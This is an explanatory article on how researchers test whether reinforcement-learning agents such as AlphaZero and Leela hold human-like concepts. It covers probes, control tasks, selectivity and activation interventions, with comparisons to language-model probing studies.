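# How to test whether reinforcement-learning agents hold human-like concepts

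## What it would mean for an agent to hold a human concept

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and sometimes receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Some agents trained this way play chess and Go better than any person, and some of those have never seen a human game. People who study their play still describe it in human terms, writing that the agent cares about king safety or is setting a trap. Researchers have tried to find out whether such descriptions correspond to anything inside the agent.

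Good play alone does not show that an agent holds a human concept. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a programmer could write a lookup table that gives the correct next board of tic-tac-toe for every sequence of moves. They think it would be unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. Whether an agent holds a concept depends on how it arrives at its moves, so most of the research looks at the agent's internals.

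### Agents and their networks

An imaginary driving agent receives a camera image many times a second and can steer, accelerate or brake. Its reward is a small bonus for progress along the road and a large penalty for hitting anything. The agent's policy is the rule that turns each image into an action, usually by giving each action a probability, such as 0.9 for braking and 0.1 for keeping going. Many agents also compute a value, a single number that estimates how well things will go from here. When somebody steps off the kerb, a competent agent's probability of braking should rise and its value should drop.

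In modern agents, a neural network computes both outputs. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the resulting list on. The most common function replaces negative numbers with zero (Freeborn, 2026, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*). Training adjusts the weights. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. We can picture them as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer.

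AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, shows how large such an agent can be. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) describes a chess network whose input is an 8 × 8 × 119 block of numbers covering the current position and the seven before it. Twenty layers follow, each with 16,384 activations. A small "policy head" then uses the last layer to compute a probability for every move, and a small "value head" uses it to compute the expected result of the game. During play, AlphaZero also runs Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and runs the network on each position it reaches. A human concept might therefore be present in the network, in the search, or only in the two combined.

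Nobody assigns a meaning to any of those 16,384 numbers. If they represent "king safety", that representation arose during training, and a researcher has to search for it.

### What counts as a concept

*Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) describes human concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, on which processes such as categorisation, inference, memory, learning and decision-making depend. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists also require that concepts recombine freely. For example, someone who has the concepts "pedestrian" and "icy road" can think about a pedestrian on an icy road without having met one. Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three main options: mental representations, abilities, and Fregean senses (roughly, abstract meanings that different thinkers can share).

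Experiments on agents need a testable definition of "concept", and three of the main studies each chose a different one. McGrath and colleagues, studying chess, used the broadest, in which a concept is any user-defined function that assigns a number to each network input, written *c* : ℝ^d → ℝ, where *d* is the size of the input. "Has the bishop pair" is a function that returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. "Mobility" returns a score for how freely the pieces can move. The definition is easy to apply but excludes almost nothing. Even a function that returns 1 whenever the number of pieces on the board is prime counts as a concept. An interesting result therefore depends on which functions the researcher picks and what the network does with them.

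Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied Hex, a board game in which each player tries to build a connected chain across the board. They defined a concept as a useful template that generalises across board configurations, such as the "bridge", a pair of pieces that the opponent cannot separate. The prime-number function does not meet this definition because it is not useful. They would say an agent understands a concept if it recognises the template and exploits its implications in play.

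Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, wanted to find chess ideas in AlphaZero that grandmasters could learn, so they defined a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it helps with a task, and a unit because it leaves out whatever is irrelevant. In their example, a person who has learned what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. In practice, they tested whether one agent could improve another's performance by passing the concept on to it. They also distinguished static concepts, which a single situation displays, from dynamic ones, which need a sequence. For a car, being on the highway is static and accelerating is dynamic.

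The three definitions differ less in practice than on paper. To check for a bridge in the Hex network, Lovering and colleagues still had to label boards as containing one or not, which amounts to defining a function of the input. The Hex and grandmaster definitions add requirements beyond that function.

### Four claims about "pedestrian ahead"

The claim that the driving agent has learned the concept "pedestrian ahead" could mean that the concept can be decoded from the agent's activations, that the agent uses it, that it carries over to unfamiliar situations, or that it matches the concept people have. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

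Decodability is the easiest to establish. A researcher labels several thousand camera images by whether a pedestrian is ahead, records the activations at one layer and fits a simple model to predict the label from them. If the model does well on new images, and better than suitable controls, the concept is decodable at that layer. The controls are needed because the information was already in the camera image. As McGrath and colleagues note, a network cannot create information about its input, but can lose it or put it into a form that a simple model can read. Li and colleagues therefore call something "learned" only if no comparably simple function could read it straight from the input.

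A decodable concept may still have no effect on what the agent does. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a layer's activations have two parts, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂. *Z*₁ carries the concept, but every later computation depends only on *Z*₂. A researcher who examines the whole layer will find the concept, even though the outputs would be the same without it.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a less artificial example, in which a network is trained to copy a human driver from images that show both the windscreen and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recorded driving very well but fails on the road. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian, she is in full view in the same image, so a probe may well be able to detect traces of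 her in the network's middle layers, but the network's braking does not depend on her. This example is an illustration, but the paper also cites measurements with the same pattern. In a near-photorealistic driving game, policies that could see the car's own past positions predicted held-out driving data better than policies that could not, but had roughly twice the collisions (6.49 against 3.38). *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls this problem a standing hazard of imitation learning.

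An agent that learns from reward would soon crash if it waited for its own brake light to come on before braking, so it would probably drop that shortcut. Other shortcuts would survive, such as watching the car in front, which works well if that car always slows for pedestrians in the training simulator. To find out whether the agent is responding to pedestrians or to the car in front, a researcher can intervene by changing the activations that seem to encode "pedestrian ahead" and seeing whether the agent brakes.

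Now suppose the car does brake, so the agent uses the concept, but the agent was trained only in daylight. At night, the relevant activations stay flat when somebody crosses, and the car drives on. The concept was real and affected behaviour, but it did not carry over to night. Li and colleagues call a representation that works only for some states of the world a "local" world model, and they speculate that general-purpose systems may offer nothing better. Freeborn expects much the same of deep learning in general, arguing that its competence tends to depend on locally reliable fragments rather than a few reusable principles.

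Finally, an agent's concept can be decodable, in use and robust in new places, yet differ from the human one in extension, the set of things it applies to. A fatal crash illustrates this, although the system involved was an engineered one with named object categories, not a reinforcement-learning agent. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted her path. *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk* (McCausland, 2019) reports that the system could classify an object as a pedestrian only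 if it was near a crosswalk. (The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the human operator's failure to watch the road, with Uber's weak safety culture contributing.) A category like that could work identically in every city and in any weather, and a tester whose scenes all had crosswalks would see no difference from the ordinary concept. Whether a test can distinguish a concept that carries over to new places from one that matches the human concept therefore depends on which situations the tester thought to include.

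The other possible difference is in the role the concept plays. An agent might have a signal that picks out exactly the people on the road but whose only effect is to press the brake. A human driver who sees a child run after a ball expects a second child, looks for a parent and slows down again at the same corner the next day. The agent's signal supports none of this. Whether to call it "pedestrian" is partly a question about words, but we can't safely make the same predictions about the agent as about the driver.

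Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent. The first two criteria correspond closely to the first two claims above, and the third is an addition. If the car brakes for a mailbox because its "pedestrian ahead" activations have come on, we can explain the braking by saying that the agent mistook the mailbox for a pedestrian. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion and argues that tying representation to one task makes claims about it less general and so less explanatory. This objection matters for the driving agent because "represents pedestrians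 for the purpose of braking" is a much weaker claim than "represents pedestrians", and most experiments support only the weaker one.

### The four methods

A linear probe, the simple model from the decodability example, is a linear function trained to predict a concept's value from the activations of a frozen network. It most directly tests whether the concept is decodable. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, warn that a probe may pick up only a correlation between the activations and the concept. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) likewise finds that the implications of a successful probe are less obvious than many papers assume.

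A concept activation vector is a direction in activation space. To find it, the researcher collects examples with and without the concept, fits a linear classifier that separates their activations, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If a small step in that direction raises an output, such as the probability of braking, that is evidence that the agent uses the concept.

With a concept bottleneck, the researcher builds the agent so that every decision passes through a layer with one unit per named concept. The researcher can also test whether the agent uses a concept by overwriting a unit such as "pedestrian ahead" by hand and checking whether the decision changes. This test doesn't show whether the unit's meaning matches its label.

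Representational similarity analysis tests whether two systems represent the same pairs of situations as similar. For example, agreement is higher if a network's activations for a cyclist and a pedestrian are close together and people also judge the two to be similar. Of the four methods, it gives the most direct evidence of whether an agent's concepts match human ones, and it doesn't require labels for individual concepts.

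None of the four specifically tests whether the concept carries over. To test this, a researcher has to repeat the measurement in situations unlike those in training, or set a behavioural test that the agent can pass only by acting as someone with the concept would. Even a probe that works on new data may not be detecting the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues point out that a network may contain a confounder that correlates with the human concept, and that success on held-out positions shows only that the correlation holds there too.

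### Why self-taught agents make a sharper test

Researchers had found human-readable concepts in neural networks before anyone studied AlphaZero, such as single units in image classifiers that respond to snow or mountain tops. McGrath and colleagues give two reasons for being cautious about such cases. First, the networks had learned entirely from data that people produced, and the classifiers had to answer in human categories. Second, none of the networks performed better than people, and simpler systems may be easier to interpret.

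In the driving example, the significance of finding a concept inside a network depends on how the network was trained. A network trained on images labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" has to compute the concept, since the concept is its output. Li and colleagues regard finding it there as uninteresting, and reserve the word "emergent" for representations that no simple function could compute from the output. A network that imitates human drivers gets no such labels, but the people it copies brake for pedestrians, so their concept has already shaped the data. An agent that learns only from progress and collisions has neither labels nor human examples. If it represents "pedestrian ahead", the most likely explanation is that the concept is useful for driving. McGrath and colleagues are hopeful that if human concepts appear in AlphaZero, they will probably appear in other strong systems.

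Self-teaching does not remove every human influence, because people still write the reward and choose the input. A penalty specifically for hitting pedestrians would introduce the concept of a pedestrian through the reward. AlphaZero's input has a separate 8 × 8 grid for each side's pieces of each type, so the network never had to discover that bishops and knights are different. In most studies, researchers also test for concepts that people have already named. Schut and colleagues describe human and machine knowledge as overlapping regions and observe that most research looks only at the overlap. An agent might represent the road using a regularity that no driver has put into words, and a probe for "pedestrian ahead" would not find it.

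## AlphaZero and chess: reading human concepts from a self-taught network

McGrath and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They released a preprint in November 2021 and published a revised paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* a year later. They trained an AlphaZero network through self-play for a million steps, saving copies along the way, and then tried to decode each concept from every layer of those copies.

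Each training step adjusts the weights once, using a batch of 4,096 positions from recent self-play games. It shifts the network's move probabilities towards those that AlphaZero's tree search produced for the same positions, and its value estimate towards the final result of each game. The network therefore learns some of what the search finds. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search.

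### Positions, concepts and the probe

The network's layers are residual blocks. Each block adds a correction to the activations it receives, so what one block computes carries forward unless a later block changes it. Each block has 16,384 activations, 256 for each of the 64 squares.

The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games that AlphaZero did not train on. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 positions for fitting each probe, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. For yes/no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. Some concepts were too rare to fill a training set of that size, and the smallest had 50,363 positions.

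Nobody could label that many positions by hand, so the labels came from code. Stockfish is a chess engine whose older versions judge a position with a formula that programmers wrote. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, describe this formula as a sum of scores for material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety, threats, space and other features. Each score is a function from a position to a number, which is how McGrath and colleagues define a concept. They used the scores from Stockfish 8, so that readers could compare the findings with an earlier book on AlphaZero's play, and added 116 concepts of their own, including simple facts about the board such as whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen.

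Let *z* be the activations after one block and *c* the value of a concept in the same position. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

*g*(*z*) = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₆₃₈₄*z*₁₆₃₈₄ + *b*

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and the constant that make the following quantity as small as possible:

average of (*g*(*z*) − *c*)² + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*₁₆₃₈₄| + |*b*|)

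The first part is the probe's average squared error on the training positions. The second part is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the probe's weights. This penalty sets the weight of any activation that hardly improves the prediction to exactly zero, so the finished probe uses only some of the activations. McGrath and colleagues call such a probe sparse. Without a penalty, a probe with more than 16,000 adjustable weights could fit chance patterns in its training positions. The researchers chose λ, the strength of the penalty, by cross-validation. For yes/no concepts, the probe also passes the sum through a function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

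The score for a numerical concept is the coefficient of determination, *r*², on the test positions:

*r*² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. An *r*² of 0.75 means that the probe's squared error is a quarter of what guessing the average would give, so its typical error is about half as large. For yes/no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled the share of correct answers so that coin-flipping scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

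### Controls

Some concepts are as easy to decode from the board as from the network, so McGrath and colleagues also fitted the same probes to the raw input. Since each type of piece has its own input grid, with a 1 on every occupied square, a linear probe can count a side's pawns by adding up one grid. Decoding the pawn count after block 5 would therefore not show what the first five blocks do. Whether a side is in check depends on where its king is, where the attacker is and whether anything stands between them, which a weighted sum of separate squares cannot express. If a probe for check fails on the input but succeeds after block 5, the first five blocks have done part of the computation needed to detect check.

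The network's layers might help a probe by accident, because even a network with random weights combines information about the squares in thousands of ways, and some of those combinations may happen to be useful. McGrath and colleagues therefore also probed the network at step 0, before any training.

As a further control, they replaced the concept's values with random labels. Probes for these labels scored zero everywhere, so the scores for real concepts probably did not come from a flaw in the procedure or from the large number of weights. But random labels have no connection with the board, so a probe for almost any function of the position, even a meaningless one, could score higher. Selectivity, a stricter measure, compares a probe's accuracy on the concept with its accuracy on a matched meaningless task.

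### What, when and where

Each probe gives a score for one concept, at one layer, in one saved copy of the network. McGrath and colleagues plotted each concept's scores as a surface, with training steps along one axis and network depth along the other, and called these what–when–where plots. The edges at layer 0 and step 0 show the scores for the raw input and the untrained network, so a reader can compare any point with both controls.

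Many of the plots have the same shape. Scores are low for the raw board and the untrained network, and they stay low in every block until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training. After that, they rise steeply over the first several blocks and level off at around block 10. From 64,000 steps onwards, the probe for Stockfish's total score reaches an *r*² above 0.75 after block 10. AlphaZero had no access to Stockfish's formula and was not rewarded for agreeing with it. Neither the raw board nor an untrained network explains the agreement, because scores are low for both.

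Some pawn concepts never became decodable at any layer. Stockfish's threats score became easier to decode as AlphaZero improved, and then harder again. After about 100,000 training steps, the material score also became harder to decode from the later layers. *r*² measures only what a linear model can extract, so when it falls, the later layers may have discarded the information, stored it in a form that a sparse linear probe cannot read, or replaced Stockfish's version of the concept with a different one. We can't tell which from the plots alone.

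*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a similar decline in a transformer, another type of chess network. The early layers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, while the deeper layers matched them less closely.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's later blocks either select moves or compute features outside the study's concept set. They also used nonnegative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels, to break the activations into recurring patterns. Most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. Schut and colleagues went further in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracting unlabelled concepts and teaching them to four grandmasters.

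One concept, the mate threat, kept getting easier to decode all the way through the network. A mate threat exists when the opponent could deliver checkmate in a single move if it were their turn, so the concept depends on a move that has not happened yet. McGrath and colleagues take this as arguable evidence that the network encodes one step of planning. But the network may instead recognise common mating patterns from the arrangement of the pieces, without computing anything that corresponds to the opponent's move, and a probe would score well in either case.

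### Smaller boards and open networks

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so outside researchers cannot repeat the original measurements. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained their own self-taught agents on boards of 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 squares, small enough for a modest research group. They probed for four concepts: having more material, being able to capture the opponent's queen, having a checkmate available and being in check. No archive of human games exists for these boards, so they generated positions through noisy self-play between saved copies of the agents. For each concept, they collected 250,000 positions with it and 250,000 without it.

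Most of the concepts became decodable during training, as in AlphaZero, and random labels again scored about zero. The two exceptions were material advantage and mate threat, which were already decodable in the 6 × 6 agent before training began. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and its residual connections, which carry the input forward. Without the untrained copy for comparison, a researcher could have concluded that the agent had learned both concepts.

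The 4 × 5 agent represented being in check only weakly, even though it played well enough to draw nearly every game, which is the correct result on that board. Hammersborg and Strümke had expected check to matter because it sharply limits which moves are legal. They suspect the concept was less useful because so few moves are possible on such a small board. An agent can evidently play well without a strong linear representation of a concept that human beginners learn early.

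Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, carried out a full-size replication using Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that trains networks in the same way as AlphaZero and publishes them. They probed 12 saved copies from a family of its networks with AlphaZero's architecture, testing for eight concepts and one set of random labels. "In check" became strongly decodable first, threats to either queen came soon after, and pawn concepts were strongest in the earlier layers. They describe the similarity to the AlphaZero results as striking. The comparison rests on the shape of the plots, since the training steps of the two systems do not line up, but the similarity makes it unlikely that the original findings were peculiar to DeepMind's network.

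### Where the probe and Stockfish disagree

A probe's mistakes can also be informative. The probe for Stockfish's total score was most accurate after block 10 of the fully trained network. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of positions where this probe's predictions were worst. In 12 of these positions, the probe predicted a much better score for White than Stockfish gave. In all 12, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

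Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen, and White can recapture on the next move. White is a queen down, so Stockfish's formula gives Black a huge advantage. A chess player would call the position roughly level, because White is about to capture Black's queen too. The prediction from AlphaZero's activations is closer to the player's view.

McGrath and colleagues propose that the difference comes from how the two engines search. Stockfish follows a sequence of captures to its end before it applies the formula, so the formula never has to account for a pending recapture. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so the network's value has to account for what is about to happen, which would require some minimal form of look-ahead.

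Pálsson and Björnsson question whether a network must learn the way AlphaZero does to detect tactics without searching. They studied the neural network that replaced the hand-written evaluation formula in newer versions of Stockfish. This network learns to evaluate positions but not to choose moves, yet it also detects forks, promotions and mating attacks without searching. Pálsson and Björnsson read McGrath and colleagues as attributing such abilities to learning a value and a policy together, and the Stockfish network shows that learning a policy is not necessary. The published AlphaZero paper puts more weight on how the search works, which this result does not directly test.

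Whatever the cause, the 12 positions show that a probe's measured error can come from a crude label. The probe had to reproduce Stockfish's score, which in these positions is a poor measure of who is winning. We can't infer from twelve extreme cases how much of the remaining error also comes from crude labels.

### What a probe score leaves open

McGrath and colleagues raise several doubts about their own method, the first being that there is no threshold at which a concept counts as represented. At an *r*² of 0.75, the network seems to encode something close to Stockfish's total score, but at 0.3 it might have a rough version of the concept, a good version of a slightly different concept, or only something correlated with it.

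That last possibility, a confounded concept, is hard to rule out in chess because many features of a position are correlated. For example, the side with more pieces usually has more available moves. Part of a mobility probe's score could therefore come from information about material, and none of the controls would reveal this.

Sparsity can also make a probe miss a concept that the network represents. AlphaZero's network applies the same computation at every square, so it might represent "a pawn on this square is pinned" with one activation per square. To decode "there is a pinned pawn somewhere", a probe would need to put weight on all 64 activations, and the L1 penalty grows with each weight. The probe may then score low because the information is spread out. Relaxing the penalty would help with such concepts, but it would also make the probe more likely to overfit the training set.

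Some concepts also mix fact with judgement. Stockfish's threats score depends on which pieces are under attack, which is a fact, and on how many points each attack is worth, which its programmers chose. A network could represent every attack on the board and still do badly on a test for this concept because it weighs the attacks differently. AlphaZero may have moved away from Stockfish's weights as it grew stronger, which could explain the late fall in its test result for threats. A narrower concept such as "the queen can be captured" avoids the problem but covers much less of what a player means by a threat.

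Pálsson and Björnsson found a clear example in Stockfish's neural network. The hand-written king-safety score, which accounts for weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king and the opponent's attacking chances, corresponded poorly to anything in the network. A researcher with only the probe score might have concluded that the network lacked the concept. But when Pálsson and Björnsson compared positions on which the two evaluations strongly disagreed, the network evaluated attacks on the king more realistically, while the formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack immediately. They conclude that the network has found a different and better way to evaluate king safety.

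### From concepts to AlphaZero's evaluation

Probing alone cannot show whether a concept affects the network's outputs. McGrath and colleagues approached this question by predicting AlphaZero's value from human concepts:

predicted value = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ + *b*)

Here *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are concept values computed directly from the position. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win), and AlphaZero's value head ends with the same function. They fitted the weights separately for each saved copy to see from the changing weights which concepts best accounted for the value at each stage of training.

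The simplest version used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights came close to the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. The result was similar across three training runs that started from different random network weights. Opening preferences were much less stable. In one well-known position of the Ruy Lopez opening, where grandmasters consider two replies about equally good, one run gave the first reply a probability of 5.5% and another gave it 92.8%.

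A second version used six of Stockfish's broader scores. The weights for material and space were clearly nonzero by 2,000 training steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became clearly nonzero only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000 steps, about when many concepts became decodable.

The sixth score, imbalance, rewards particular combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. Probes could decode it from the early layers but not from the last one, and its weight in the regression was close to zero throughout almost all of training. The results from the two methods are consistent and suggest that a concept can be decodable inside the network without playing a direct part in its evaluation.

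Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied games between saved copies of the network. The copy from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the copy from 16,000, which he attributed mainly to a better grasp of material. He saw king safety as the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps. This order matches the regression results, but it rests on the judgment of one expert, who also co-wrote the paper.

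The regression is still correlational. It relates Stockfish's scores for a position to AlphaZero's value for the same position, without using the network's activations. A network that never computed mobility could still produce a positive weight for it if its value output depended on something that usually accompanies mobility. The weights also depend on which other concepts are in the equation, because the regression divides a shared effect among related concepts. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge the same limitation in their small-board work. Their agents represented material advantage, but the researchers could not guarantee that the agents had connected it with winning, as people do.

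To show more than correlation, researchers have to change the activations. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, did this with a newer Leela network, a 15-layer transformer, using the same Stockfish 8 concepts. They worked out which moves the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, then calculated how much each layer's moves would, on average, raise or lower each concept score. Moves from the early and middle layers tended to create threats and expose the opponent's king. Moves from later layers shifted towards protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

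This shift sometimes made the network's play worse. In many chess puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, but the final output replaced it with a quieter one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such cases, 87.3% of which involved a sacrifice. They suspected that a learned preference for safe play was the cause. To test this, they computed the direction in which a small change to the activations would most strongly alter the safety of the chosen moves, and pushed the activations the opposite way. Their most effective intervention, made at the second-to-last layer, reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than pushing in random directions produced, though the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

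This is much stronger evidence than a regression weight, since the experimenters changed the activations and the play changed as they had predicted. But it supports a narrower claim than "Leela has the concept of a threat", because Sandmann and colleagues derived the direction from its effect on the network's moves and did not look for where the network represents threats. They also ran the intervention on only one network.

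Using the same puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues trained probes to predict the third move of the winning line from Leela's activations. The probes' accuracy was up to 90% in puzzles that Leela solved and up to 79% in puzzles where it played the wrong move. Cutting a single connection that carried this information made the correct first move less likely, so the information had some influence on the output, but too little to determine the move.

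## Probes that find what a network does not use: evidence from language models

Leela's activations often contained the winning line even in puzzles it failed. The same happens in language models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a model's final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Language researchers had already tested more directly whether probes can find information a network does not use. They trained networks on tasks for which a property was useless, then probed for that property.

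### A property that could not help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used a task called natural language inference. The network receives two sentences and determines whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. It turns each sentence into a vector and combines the two vectors to produce an answer. The probes take the sentence vectors as input.

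The researchers probed for three properties: the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the direct object is singular or plural. They took a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help a network choose between the three answers. They built similar sets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

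For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the full collection, where the property varied. They then froze all the networks and trained probes on separate sentences that included both values of the property. None of the words that carried the property in the probe's test sentences appeared in its training sentences, so the probe could not score well by memorising, for example, which verbs are in the past tense.

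The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the four network designs, a recurrent network that averages its internal states over the sentence. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. "Pretrained" networks started with word embeddings, vectors for individual words that another system had learned from large amounts of text. The others started with random word vectors.

| Property | Pretrained, property varied | Pretrained, property constant | Random start, property varied | Random start, property constant |
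|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding the property constant barely changed the probe's accuracy, lowering it by at most 2.6 percentage points across the four designs with pretrained embeddings. The probe detected tense just as accurately in a network that had no use for it, so the accuracy in the first column does not show that the network uses tense to draw inferences.

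Ravichander and colleagues sorted sentences by tense using automatic rules that matched the probing benchmark's labels 89.4% of the time, so the past-tense set probably contained some present-tense sentences. Nobody knows how much the ordinary task depends on tense. The experiment shows that a probe can find a property that a network does not need, but it does not show that the network trained on ordinary data ignores tense.

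### Why an unneeded property stays readable

One reason probes find information a network does not use is that information in the input remains unless something removes it. Training rewards the network for correct answers, and keeping an irrelevant detail usually does not make the answers worse. Ravichander and colleagues demonstrated this with strings of letters. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Networks with smaller layers encoded it less clearly but did the task equally well, which suggests that irrelevant details occupy spare capacity.

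Features from pretrained embeddings also persist through training. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaging network on the full collection, replacing the pretrained embeddings with random vectors cut the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. So about two-thirds of the accuracy above chance had come from the embeddings, and much less from training on inference.

Finally, the probe may learn to compute the concept on its own. A large enough probe could learn to detect check from the raw board position, so its success would reveal nothing about the network being probed. Ravichander and colleagues used a probe with a hidden layer of 200 units, which can compute more than a linear probe. In their letter experiment, however, bigger probes did not necessarily score higher, so probe size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

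A layer with only two units is enough to show how a concept can be perfectly decodable and have no effect. Suppose a driving agent has learned to brake whenever the car in front brakes. Let *b* be 1 when the car in front is braking and 0 otherwise, and let *c* be 1 when a pedestrian is ahead and 0 otherwise. The two units compute:

*u*₁ = *b* + *c*

*u*₂ = 1 + *b* − *c*

The agent's braking output is (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − 1)/2, and a linear probe for the pedestrian computes (*u*₁ − *u*₂ + 1)/2.

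| Car in front brakes (*b*) | Pedestrian ahead (*c*) | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | Probe | Braking output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe is right in every row, but the braking output always equals *b*. When a pedestrian appears, *u*₁ rises by 1 and *u*₂ falls by 1. The output gives both units a weight of ½, so the two changes cancel: ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. The concept's direction (1, −1) is perpendicular to the output weights (½, ½). Each unit responds to pedestrians and feeds the brake, so a researcher who examined the units one at a time could easily think that the agent reacts to pedestrians.

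### Control tasks and selectivity

To check whether a probe has learned the concept itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving it a meaningless task of the same form. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, using a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "cat" drew "verb", it was a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn such a task only by memorising the words one by one. They defined:

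selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was 0.1 percentage points better on the real task but much better at memorising.

Selectivity can also show a difference between layers that accuracy barely shows. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the same layer of an untrained version of the network, but selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

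The control works because each word keeps its random tag, so a probe that memorises the tags can apply them to new sentences. The random labels in the AlphaZero study had no such regularity. Chess has no obvious counterpart to a word that recurs with a fixed label, so researchers have to design a matched control for each game, such as the shuffled boards used for Hex.

Other researchers dispute how well control tasks work even for language. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task, so the control is unlike the real problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that the method itself could learn very little. The paper questions whether random tags guarantee that the representation contains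 nothing useful for the control task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks are unnecessary when the probe's training and test words do not overlap, because memorising words then cannot help.

Ravichander and colleagues had separated the words in this way, and their probes still found properties that the networks did not need. High selectivity is therefore evidence that a concept can be decoded from a network, but not that the network uses it.

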